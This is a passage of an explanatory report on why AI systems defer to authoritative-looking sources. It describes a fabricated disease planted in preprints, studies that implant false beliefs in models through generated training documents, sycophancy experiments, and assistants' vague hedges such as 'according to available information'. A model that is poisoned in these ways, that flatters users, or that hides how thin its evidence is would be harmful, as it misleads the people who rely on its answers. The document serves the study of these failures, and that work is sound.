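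The prestige of the journal had no consistent effect. Across four tiers, each model's error rate varied by less than 4 points and didn't rise or fall steadily. Job titles had a much clearer ranking in the experiments with endorsed answers, perhaps because a model has to have learned about a particular journal to judge it, just as it does with a real news site.

The citation's position in the sentence mattered more. Opening with "According to" and the source was the most or second most harmful format in five of the seven models, and giving only an author's name and a year was the least harmful in six.

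### An invented disease

In 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up a condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by staring at screens and rubbing one's eyes too much. Tangermann recounts in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that the team uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server, a site where researchers post papers before peer review. Both studies have since been removed.

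According to NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition*, ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot were among the AI assistants that described bixonimania, an invented eye condition, as real. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that ChatGPT might have suggested bixonimania to someone who described only sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids.

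The case shows that claims from a fake paper on a preprint server can end up in an assistant's answer, but it doesn't show that the scientific format was the reason, because nobody planted a second invented disease in blog posts for comparison. Since the name is invented, anyone who searches for bixonimania will find only the fake papers and whatever repeats them. A model asked about it is in the same position as one that has only fan fiction to answer from. The lack of other sources doesn't explain an answer that names bixonimania to someone who describes only the symptoms, because sore, itchy eyes have many real causes, which a model's training data covers at length.

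## Why models defer to text that looks authoritative

A model's trust in a fake paper or a forged notice could arise at several stages. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text and may also learn that some kinds of source are worth following. Later training rewards it for answers that people rate highly. When someone asks it a question, a search engine chooses the pages it reads. Researchers have demonstrated parts of each explanation, mostly in artificial settings.

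### Learning which sources are useful

Signs of a text's origin help a model predict the next words during pretraining. A date in an encyclopedia article, for example, is more likely than one in a forum post to match the dates on other pages. Training that rewards accurate prediction should therefore make a model sensitive to domain names, official headings and sober prose. Researchers have tested only parts of this argument, by adding source labels to training text.

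Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies. One-eighth of the text described people whose facts each appeared 100 times. The rest was filler about people drawn from a pool of 100 million others, most of whom never appeared. With the filler, the models stored up to 20 times less information about the first group. When the researchers put a special token at the start of each biography in the first group, the reduction shrank to a factor of two, although the models were given no explanation of the token. But the facts in the filler were rare rather than false, so the models had learned where to find repeated facts, which aren't necessarily true.

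Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used real web pages. They put each page's domain name in front of its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters then averaged 56.7% on ten tests, against 55.7% without the labels. An unlabelled model needed 50% more text to do as well. (They ran each version only once.)

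Random strings worked just as well as the domain names. The labels therefore seem to help by showing which pages belong together, and the model doesn't need prior information about Wikipedia's reputation. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) supports this explanation, since web addresses sped up training in its experiments and explicit quality scores did not. Topic labels helped in the first paper but made no noticeable difference in the second. According to *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), labels can also impair a model's ability to infer unstated features of a text from a short passage.

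The labels also affected how the trained model answered questions. Gao and colleagues' model scored 60.9% on a commonsense test when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 53.6% with 4chan's address and 54.7% with no address. Invented addresses also raised scores, so a forger could exploit the effect. But they made little difference to a model trained without labels, and most training doesn't add labels. The test also measured how well the model answered from what it had learned in training, not whether an address made it accept a claim.

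### How a source can acquire a track record

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing belief by examining whether a model absorbs new claims more readily from a source that was right before.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random strings, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". The training text included questions and answers that gave facts about a string, such as that xyz was a queen, and definitions that gave the name behind a string. Each definition began with one of two random tags. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, while those with the second never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might say that "abc" was Socrates when the answers about abc were false of Socrates.

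In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new strings, some with each tag, but on no questions about them. They then asked it about the people these strings named. It answered more questions correctly when the definition had the reliable tag. Neither tag meant anything at the start, so the difference must come from how reliable each tag had been in the first stage. This resembles experienced credibility, which the Ardmouth notice lacks.

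The researchers also made the tags less dependable. When the reliable tag was right only half the time, the model ignored the tags. When it was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one. Following a tag with that record is reasonable without other evidence, but here the training answers contradicted the false definitions. The model's deference to the tag is therefore a small-scale example of authority bias produced entirely by training.

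Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't have a settled explanation. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, and they suggest that the step for learning a reliable definition comes to point in the same direction as the step for learning the matching answers. They measured this as

alignment = (g₁ · g₂) / (|g₁| |g₂|)

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients, the directions of change, for a definition and for its answers. The value is 1 when the two directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Alignment was higher for new definitions with the reliable tag, even before the model had trained on any of them. But the effect on answers was small, the data were artificial, and on one test a tag that the model had never seen did better than the reliable one. As with Hovland and Weiss's students, some of the gap may come from discounting the bad source.

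A larger experiment found no such effect for named authorities. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 generated documents supporting a false claim, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One version of the documents cited well-known people and institutions, another cited invented ones, and a third cited none. The model came to believe the claims equally in all three. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, although the change also made the documents more generic.

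*Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (2023) also found that style matters. False text lowered models' accuracy most when it read like research papers and least when it read like Twitter posts. So the way a document is written may matter more in training than the names in it. Names may still matter when sources disagree, though. In Slocum and colleagues' study, all 40,000 documents supported the same claim, so a famous name could add little.

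### Training on claims marked as false

Web pages often repeat a false claim to debunk it. This repetition can do harm because models do not learn from the warnings in the way people are expected to.

Slocum and colleagues tested this by putting a disclaimer at the top of every training document. The short version stated that the document was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. They used 24 claims, from blatant errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, to plausible ones, such as a golfer having turned down a move to a rival tour.

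The disclaimers reduced belief in the blatant errors but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible claims. When the researchers asked the models directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily picked out the disclaimers and recognised the documents as false. Kawada and Kellis used logic puzzles and found the same gap between checking and answering.

One likely reason a warning did not stop the model from learning the false claims is that training still scores the model on predicting the words that follow the disclaimer. Learning the claims improves those predictions even when a warning comes first. The researchers succeeded with a different instruction, training the model on conversations that began by listing the false claims and telling it to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer treated the claims as true. They suggest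 that the model had learned the claims as part of a role, but they did not test that explanation separately. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents.

Correcting the claim itself seems to work better than labelling it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) used Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires that falsely reported more than 180 arson arrests in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, corrected versions or neutral text, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings.

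The model asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 were replies to prompts that never mentioned arson. Requests for a public briefing produced the claim most often, in seven of nine answers. The totals are small, and the three training runs with false posts varied, producing five, two and eight assertions. The models and the amounts of text also differ from those of Slocum and colleagues, so the comparison between corrections and disclaimers is only suggestive.

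A model may repeat a false claim without using it consistently. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of cases. The models then played a guessing game in which a fixed rule picked one of eight cities based on their yes-or-no answers. The false training raised the false capital's share of picks by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

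The false beliefs that Slocum and colleagues implanted in models spread further, affecting tasks such as writing code for an oven. The variety of their documents may partly explain this. With the total held at 40,000 documents, more variety made little difference to how models answered direct questions but a large difference to how they answered indirect ones.

### Rewards for supported answers

After pretraining, developers train assistants on examples of good answers and on people's ratings. An assistant that reads documents also has to be faithful, which means that its answer should state what the documents support. This usefully discourages models from making things up, but a faithful answer can still be false if the document is wrong. In Ardmouth, the forged notice supports "31 May", so that answer is faithful even though the correct date is 30 June. An assistant that gave the correct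 date from memory would be unfaithful.

If a model always repeats the one document it has, then

P(answer is true) = P(document is true)

Perfect faithfulness therefore makes the answer exactly as reliable as the page.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) shows how training can reward a model for quoting a source without testing whether the source is correct. The system, GopherCite, answered questions and backed each answer with a quotation from a web page. Raters judged whether the answer was a reasonable reply to the question and whether the quotation supported it. The researchers trained a second model to predict which answers raters preferred, then trained GopherCite to score well with that model.

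The instructions did tell raters to mark an answer as unsupported if they happened to know it was false. But few raters would know the closing date of a small council's grant scheme, and a line from the forged notice would look like excellent support. As in Ashkinaze and colleagues' prompts, "verified" in the paper's title refers to the quotation, not the claim. Menick and colleagues warn that supported claims can be false and that the system sometimes chose misleading evidence even from authoritative sources.

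This shows what the raters rewarded, but showing that the reward made the model more deferential would require comparing the model before and after the reward was applied.

Deliberate training can make a model defer to a marker. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained models to accept any statement inside a special tag. They then put 80 false facts in the tag and argued against each one in four conversations. After two rebuttals, the trained models still held the false fact in 47% to 55% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. The researchers also measured how strongly a model's internal activity registered a statement as false. In the trained models, this reading was 0.31 to 0.34 for false statements outside the tag and almost zero for the same statements inside it. Ordinary training doesn't aim for this, but rewarding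 a model for sticking to supplied documents might have a similar, milder effect.

### Pleasing the user

Preference training might also teach a model to agree with whoever is asking. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this explanation in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, using Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two GPT-5.6 models. They took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and added a claim that a plausible wrong option was right. The models switched to that option far more often when the claim came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user. When the user and the source backed different wrong options, models that changed their answer chose the source's option more often than the user's.

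In another test, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's mistaken belief had about the same influence in both cases. This counts against the idea that models knowingly flatter a particular reader. Preference training could still be a cause, because a habit learned from raters' preferences could persist even when the model is told that no rater will see the answer.

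Models that defer more to users also seem to defer more to sources. Opus 5 adopted users' suggestions 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. It also followed credible sources less often (27% against 98%), even when doing so would have corrected a mistake. In smaller open models, switching off a tiny set of parameters that supported agreement with users also made the models accept fewer corrections from reliable sources. Deference to authority may therefore be part of a general tendency to use whatever the prompt supplies, which would make it hard to remove without also making models resist correction.

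Kawada and Kellis studied models' internal activity to find out why checking an answer so often fails to affect whether a model uses it. In Llama, they could detect the model's assessment of a supplied answer, but altering that assessment had almost no effect on the final answer. In Gemma, the same kind of change did affect the final answer. Some models therefore appear to have a working check that barely influences what they answer, though the experiment can't identify which stage of training is responsible.

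### When the search finds only one page

A model can only compare the pages it receives, whatever it has learned about sources. GopherCite sent each question to Google Search and wrote several candidate answers, each from a single search result. It then showed the user the candidate with the highest predicted rating. Menick and colleagues did not try to screen out untrustworthy documents before passing them to the model.

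A forged notice could do well at both steps. A page that closely matches the question is easier to find, and Wan and colleagues found that models reading such pages also tend to favor them over competing ones. A single line giving the date makes a convincing quotation. GopherCite could decline to answer when the predicted rating was low. Declining up to a third of factual questions raised the share of high-quality answers from 80% to 90%, but this safeguard would probably miss a forgery with a clear quotation.

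Ahdritz and Kleiman's failure rates for o3, 99.8% with fan fiction alone and 2.8% when *Britannica* contradicted it, give a sense of how much the search matters. Suppose that every search returns the bad page and that a share s of searches also returns a good one. Then

error rate = (1 − s) × 99.8% + s × 2.8%

If s is 60%, the error rate is about 42%. Halving the model's failures on contradictory pages would only lower it to 41%, while raising s to 90% would lower it to 12.5%. Real results contain more than two pages and less obvious fakes, so these figures illustrate the relationship but don't estimate it for any assistant.

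The value of s is likely to be low for obscure questions. A famous date appears on thousands of pages, but the deadline for a council grant may appear on only one. Anyone who plants a page on such an obscure subject competes with few others.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Models learn sources' track records in pretraining | New claims sink in more with a label that was right before | Yes with random tags; no effect of famous names in a larger model |
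| Training absorbs content despite warnings | Disclaimers do little against plausible claims | Yes, with generated documents |
| Raters reward support more than truth | Deference grows after preference training | Needs a before-and-after comparison |
| Models try to please the user | Deference falls when the user can't see the answer | Little change in four recent models |
| Search supplies too few pages | Errors cluster where no reliable page turns up | Yes with supplied documents; live search would be a harder test |

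The pretraining explanation also predicts that models judge familiar types of source better than obscure outlets, which fits the low source discernment that Ashkinaze and colleagues measured. It also fits the steering experiment, in which a vector built from writing style changed the effect of job titles. But neither experiment varied how the models were trained, so a habit learned from raters could also explain both results. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the same endorsed exam questions to a model before and after preference training. If the model already follows the physician more than the student before that training, raters can't be the only cause.

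## What "according to available information" says and leaves out

A model that has accepted a claim still has to put it into words, and it can use several kinds of hedge to do so. One is the phrase in the Ardmouth answer, "according to available information".

### Kinds of hedge

*Hedges* (Lakoff, 1973) defines hedges as words "whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". For Lakoff, "A penguin is sort of a bird" is true or close to it, while "A robin is sort of a bird" is false, because a robin is a bird without qualification. He described categories with blurred edges using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. For example, a man of 5'11" might be tall to degree 0.8.

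That degree isn't a probability, because the man's height is known and only the point where "tall" begins is vague. Similarly, "The water plant has sort of closed" describes a plant that is partly shut, perhaps one that still pumps water but no longer treats it. Someone who writes "The water plant may have closed" doesn't know whether it is open or shut.

Most of the hedges on Lakoff's list, such as "loosely speaking" and "more or less", work like "sort of". The closest to attribution are "self-styled" and "he calls himself a", which present a description as the person's own. But he credits Robin Lakoff with observing that "I suppose", "I guess" and "I think" turn a statement into a hedged assertion.

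Five kinds of hedge matter in an assistant's answers. "May" weakens the claim itself, while "I think" weakens only the speaker's commitment to it. "According to the water company" attributes the claim to a named source, and "according to available information" attributes it to an unnamed body of evidence. A general disclaimer, such as a line under the chat box about AI making mistakes, applies equally to every answer.

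Linguists use the term "evidentiality" for the marking of where information came from. Some languages build it into their grammar. Turkish has one past-tense ending for events the speaker witnessed and another for events the speaker heard about or inferred. In English it is optional, so someone can say "the plant has closed" without indicating whether she saw the locked gates or read about the closure.

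### One page, five answers

Suppose an unsigned page, dated 3 March, says that Ardmouth's water plant has closed. On 20 March an assistant finds this page and nothing else on the subject. It could answer in five ways.

| Answer | What the speaker is committed to | If the plant turns out to be open |
|---|---|---|
| "The water plant may have closed." | Closure is possible, as far as the speaker knows | The answer was not false |
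| "I think the water plant has closed." | The speaker believes that it has closed | The belief was wrong, but the answer may have been sincere |
| "According to an unsigned page dated 3 March, the water plant has closed." | The page exists and makes this claim | The answer is still true |
| "According to available information, the water plant has closed." | The speaker has some information to this effect | The answer is still true |
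| "The water plant has closed. AI can make mistakes." | The plant has closed | The answer was false |

A reader may infer a good deal more than the speaker is committed to. The next table gives plausible inferences, though readers will differ.

| Hedge | Number of sources | Independence | Date | Whether anyone checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "May" | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Perhaps, without a firm result |
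| "I think" | Perhaps none but memory | Unclear | As old as the speaker's knowledge | Probably not |
| Named page | One | Nothing to compare it with | 3 March | No sign of it |
| "Available information" | Several | Separate sources that agree | Recent | Somebody searched |
| General disclaimer | Enough for a flat statement | Unclear | Current | Probably |

Only the answer that names the page shows the reader that the assistant relied on an unsigned page that is 17 days old. The answer with "available information" is just as safe for the speaker, since it also remains true if the plant is open, but it can make the evidence seem much stronger.

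Suppose she starts out thinking closure is as likely as not, and that pages like this one are right 70% of the time. One page gives odds of 7 to 3 in favour of closure, or 70%. If she takes the vague phrase to mean that three independent pages agree, she will multiply the odds by 7/3 three times and reach about 12.7 to 1, or 93%, so the wording alone adds 23 points.

The disclaimer should not change her estimate. It appears equally often under true and false answers, so it multiplies the odds by 1 in the Bayesian calculation. At most, it reminds her that the assistant makes mistakes in general.

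Naming a source also carries a risk, because the speaker is then claiming that the source said it. With the forged deadline notice, "According to the Ardmouth Grants Office, applications close on 31 May" would be false, since the office never saw the notice. An assistant could truthfully write "According to a page headed Public Notice 14/26" instead. An assistant that copies the name on a document without checking it can therefore mislead the resident more than one that names no source.

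### Why the vague phrase suggests a search

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how a speaker can suggest something without stating it. He called such a suggestion an implicature. In his account, people in conversation expect one another to cooperate by giving as much information as the purpose requires, saying only what they have evidence for, keeping to the point and being clear. A listener finds the implicature by working out what else must be true if the speaker is cooperating.

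A resident who reads "According to available information, the water plant has closed" could reason that someone must have searched, since nobody can report on the available information without looking for it. If the search had found only one unsigned page, a cooperative writer would have said so, because that takes only a few words and matters to anyone deciding whether to store water. The resident could then conclude that the search probably found more, and that the results probably agreed, since the writer would have mentioned any disagreement too. People make inferences like these quickly and seldom spell them out.

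"According to available information, the water plant has closed" suggests that someone searched and that the sources agreed, but it doesn't state either. Grice's test is whether the speaker can cancel the suggestion without contradiction. The speaker can do so here, since "According to available information, which consists of one unsigned page, the water plant has closed" is odd but consistent. Adding "the" changes the meaning slightly. "According to the available information" seems to refer to all of it, so a page that contradicted the claim would arguably make the sentence false.

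Lakoff gives an example of the same gap between strict meaning and effect. A sergeant who tells a private "You might want to close that window" hasn't, strictly speaking, given an order, but essentially he has. Similarly, an assistant that writes "according to available information" hasn't, strictly speaking, claimed that several sources agree.

A reader may also draw the opposite inference and take the phrase as a sign of doubt, since someone who knew that the plant had closed would normally just say so. Grice's account allows for both inferences, and the one a reader draws depends on what she expects of the speaker. If she has seen the phrase at the top of every answer, she may infer nothing from it. Only experiments on readers can show which reaction is common.

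Grice's account is also difficult to apply to a language model. It assumes that speakers choose their words with a listener in mind, whereas a model may produce the phrase because it is common in similar text. A resident who reasons as she would about a human speaker could then be relying on a choice that nobody made. Even so, when an assistant has retrieval, the phrase usually implies correctly that it ran a search. The phrase also implies that the results agreed, which doesn't hold when the search returns a single page.

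### When attribution is the honest wording

Attribution is also a basic part of honest reporting. In the first hour after a fire at the plant, a reporter may know only what the fire service has told her. "The fire service says the plant has closed" is then more accurate than "The plant has closed". It is also more useful than "The plant may have closed", because the reader learns whom to ask.

An assistant that accurately reports what a document says, and attributes the claim to it, can give a true answer even when the document is wrong. "The notice gives 31 May as the closing date" is true even if the real deadline is 30 June. An assistant that can't check a claim has good reason to word it this way, and a rule against attribution would push it to either state the claim as fact or say nothing.

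Vague phrases can be useful too. Early accounts of an event often change, so "according to early reports" is a useful warning. An assistant that has read a dozen independent reports that agree can't list them all in one sentence. If it writes "according to available information", the reader's usual inferences will be correct. Reporters also sometimes withhold a name to protect a source, but they can still describe the person, for example as "an engineer at the plant". An assistant working from public web pages rarely has a source to protect.

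The stronger complaint about "according to available information" is that it leaves out details the assistant has and the reader lacks. The assistant can state them briefly, as in "One unsigned page, dated 3 March, says the plant has closed. I found no statement from the water company." The second sentence gives the reader a search result she would otherwise have to guess, though it is honest only if the assistant did look for such a statement. In a fast-moving story, the assistant could likewise give the time of the latest report and name whoever issued it.

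### Whether models' hedges match their confidence

Words such as "probably" could still be informative if each model used them consistently. A reader might then learn that one model's "perhaps" means "almost certainly". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models are consistent enough for this, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions.

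They told each model to answer briefly and to hedge according to how uncertain it was, with at most one hedge per sentence. To estimate its confidence in a sentence, they sampled 20 more responses to the same question. Another model then judged whether the sentence was consistent with each of them, and the researchers calculated

confidence = 1 − (contradictions + ½ × undecided cases) / 20

If 15 of the new responses agree with the sentence, three contradict it and two don't settle the matter, confidence is 1 − 4/20, or 0.80. A hedge's value is the average confidence of the sentences in which the model used it. Liu and Cohan calculated this separately for each set of questions and left out any hedge that a model used fewer than ten times.

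The table gives some of the values for Qwen3-32B. PopQA has questions about people and works that are often obscure, SimpleQA has short factual questions chosen to be difficult, HaluEval includes tasks in spotting made-up content, and SciQ has science exam questions.

| Hedge | PopQA | SimpleQA | HaluEval | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Apparently | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
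| Might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

This model's answer was more stable when it wrote "might" about science (0.86) than when it wrote "probably" about an obscure film director (0.66). Within a set of questions, more confident hedges mostly go with more stable answers, but the values are often close together. On the science questions, "probably" and "possibly" differ by only 0.10.

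Liu and Cohan then used each hedge's average to predict the model's confidence in new sentences containing it. The average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 across models when the new questions came from the same set, and from 0.12 to 0.29 when they came from a different set. The error rose for every model, and GPT-5's went from 0.11 to 0.26. Knowing what "probably" indicates about GPT-5's confidence in one subject would therefore be a poor guide to what it indicates in another.

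The models seemed to do better at keeping their hedges in the same order, but much of what stayed consistent was whether they hedged at all. Between sets of questions, the rank correlation was 0.83 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Qwen3-32B, where 1 means an identical order. These figures count the absence of a hedge as one more hedge. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlations fell to 0.33 and 0.27, and 11 of the 13 models showed a drop.

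A hedge does not always mark a less confident answer. On the science questions, GPT-5's sentences with "most likely" had an average confidence of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for its unhedged sentences. Some of its hedges did mark unstable answers, such as "not completely sure", which averaged only 0.26 on PopQA.

Part of the variation comes from the difficulty of the questions. In seven of the models, a hedge's value correlated with the model's accuracy across the sets at above 0.6, so the same word went with less confidence on harder questions. A reader could allow for this if she knew how hard her question was, but people asking about an unfamiliar subject usually don't know that.

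When Liu and Cohan told four models that they had excellent awareness of their own uncertainty, in all four the values for different hedges moved closer together relative to their average. The ratio of spread to average fell most in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.29 to 0.13.

These results come from models that were told to hedge, so they don't show how often assistants hedge unprompted. The researchers also turned extended reasoning off where they could and otherwise kept it to a minimum. A model that reasons at length might notice its own uncertainty more often.

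How a user tells a story can also affect hedging slightly. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge everyday moral dilemmas from Reddit and explain their verdicts. They scored the explanations by counting confident words such as "clearly" and subtracting tentative ones such as "perhaps". Retelling the dilemmas in the third person raised the score by 0.082 per 100 words, or roughly one word in 1,200, which no reader would notice. The retelling also often changed the verdict, so the models may just have been explaining different conclusions.

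### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the source

Liu and Cohan's measure captures whether a model would give the same answer again, but not whether the source of that answer is reliable. An assistant that has read only the unsigned page about the water plant will probably answer "closed" all 20 times, which gives a confidence of 1. To match that confidence exactly, the assistant would have to state the answer without hedging, even if the page were right only half the time.

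The two kinds of doubt call for different wording because the reader needs to respond to them differently. If the model is answering from memory and wavers between "open" and "closed", "I'm not sure" is accurate, and she should look the matter up. If it has one doubtful page, its answer is steady but the source is in doubt, so she needs to know which page it used. If two pages disagree, she needs both claims and their sources. "According to available information" could introduce the answer in any of these cases, so she can't tell from it which one applies, and "probably" is little better.

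Liu and Cohan's results don't show how often assistants use vague attribution. They used a model to extract the hedges from each answer and told it to skip phrases that mention information, a knowledge base or historical records. Their instructions listed "Most biographical accounts indicate" as a phrase to avoid because it was too specific to reuse in other sentences. However, a worked example in the same instructions does extract "based on the available information", so a few such phrases may have got through. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's examples of tentative words, such as "seems" and "possibly", don't include attribution phrases either.

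A useful count would also need to record which pages the assistant retrieved for each answer, to separate answers based on many reports from those based on one.

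## How readers judge hedged and cited answers

A reader who sees "According to available information, applications close on 31 May" might take the opening phrase as a warning, or as a sign that someone has looked into it. Several experiments have tested how people react to hedges. Many measure reliance, meaning whether people act on or adopt an answer, because people don't always act on the trust they report. Explicit hedges such as "I'm not sure" reduce reliance, but this helps readers only if the hedges appear mainly in wrong answers or prompt people to check.

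### First-person and impersonal hedges

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 online workers in the United States to answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw a fictional search assistant's answers, adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One of these groups saw no hedges. In the other two, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but it seems like"). The table gives percentages.

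| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the assistant | 80.9 | 74.8 | 77.6 | 58.4 |
| Correct overall | 63.9 | 72.8 | 67.9 | 74.2 |
| Correct when the assistant was right | 88.5 | 90.2 | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| Correct when the assistant was wrong | 33.0 | 47.8 | 40.1 | 64.7 |

First-person hedges significantly reduced readers' agreement with the assistant and improved their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, but these could have been due to chance. Nearly all the improvement came on questions the assistant got wrong. Readers who saw first-person hedges still did worse on those questions than people who had no assistant.

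This comparison between groups makes the impersonal hedge look weaker than it was. Within the impersonal group, agreement fell from 84.7% for answers without a hedge to 70.9% for answers with one, a significant drop. In the first-person group, it fell from 79.5% to 73.4%, which wasn't significant. First-person hedges may have made people warier of the assistant in general. When the assistant was wrong and didn't hedge, the first-person group answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with about 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that saw no hedges.

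Kim and colleagues hedged half of the answers at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. The hedges could still help by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers, compared with 23.0% of unhedged ones. But hedges also made people reject correct answers. In the impersonal group, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the assistant was wrong and lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the assistant was right. The hedge may not account for all of these changes, because it replaced the "Yes" or "No" that opened the original answer.

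The wording also affected people's answers when the researchers asked why the assistant had expressed uncertainty. In the impersonal group, 51.5% mentioned conflicting or unreliable information, or a hard question, compared with 41.3% of the first-person group. Only 7.4% of the impersonal group blamed the assistant's own limits, compared with 20.7% of the first-person group. Readers seem to draw conclusions about the evidence from how a hedge is worded, as Grice's account would predict.

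First-person hedges made people less willing to use the assistant, with an average rating of 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 for answers without hedges and 3.36 for impersonal hedges. A company that wants people to keep using its product therefore has a reason to choose impersonal wording. Even so, Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* draws on this study to recommend first-person hedges. It also warns that attempts to reduce overreliance can backfire. One of its examples is "I am 60% confident that…", a numerical wording that Kim and colleagues didn't test.

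### Phrases that people do and don't rely on

"I'm not sure" is a strong hedge. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested many opening phrases for answers to trivia questions, including those below, and measured how often people relied on the answers.

| Opening phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
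| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "It's most likely" | 84% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. But people relied on "It's most likely" as often as on "I am sure it's", so a phrase that linguists classify as a hedge can still do little to make readers cautious.

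Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested whether people treat phrases such as "I think it's…" the same way in different languages. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. Each question was followed by only the start of an AI's answer, containing one of these phrases, and the person chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

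People relied on 66.3% of confidently worded answers in English, 54.5% in French, 61.9% in German and 78.9% in Japanese. The same people also relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. Hedges are more common in Japanese, and Rathi and colleagues suggest that this leads readers to discount them. If so, users may learn to skip the phrase "according to available information" when an assistant puts it at the top of every answer.

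The researchers then estimated how often a confident answer would mislead someone:

overreliance risk = P(person relies, given confident wording) × P(answer is wrong, given confident wording)

For GPT-4o in English, this is 66.3% × 11.3%, or about 7.5%. In Japanese it is 78.9% × 14.9%, or about 11.7%. These estimates combine reliance rates from geography trivia with error rates from multiple-choice exams. They cover only confidently worded answers, and GPT-4o hedged in most of its Japanese answers (59%), so they are not enough to tell whether Japanese speakers rely on more wrong answers overall.

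A high reliance rate is not necessarily excessive. Nearly 89% of GPT-4o's confident English answers were right, so relying on two-thirds of them could be sensible. Answers with no marker of confidence are more worrying. According to Rathi and colleagues, people tend to rely on them even more than on confident answers, and models seldom express confidence or doubt unless the prompt asks for it.

### How well readers can tell right answers from wrong ones

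Readers also judge an answer by the explanation that comes with it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers or to its own answer being true. Across the experiments, 301 people in the United States read the models' explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

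To find out whether confidence was too high or too low, the researchers sorted the answers into bins by confidence and calculated

calibration error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |average confidence in bin − share correct in bin|

A reader who gives every answer a 90% chance of being right when 60% are right has an error of 0.30. A reader with a low error may still be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the researchers also measured discrimination, the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A reader who guesses would score 0.5 on average.

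With the models' ordinary explanations, readers scored about 0.59 to 0.60 on discrimination, while the models' own confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models' confidence therefore contained usable information about their mistakes that their explanations did not convey. Readers' calibration was also worse than the models'. UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, reported in a press release that people generally overestimate the models' accuracy. The choice of questions may have contributed to this. The researchers sampled questions across all levels of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right, so readers who expected the accuracy models reach on easier questions would have guessed too high. The choice of questions wouldn't explain the poor discrimination.

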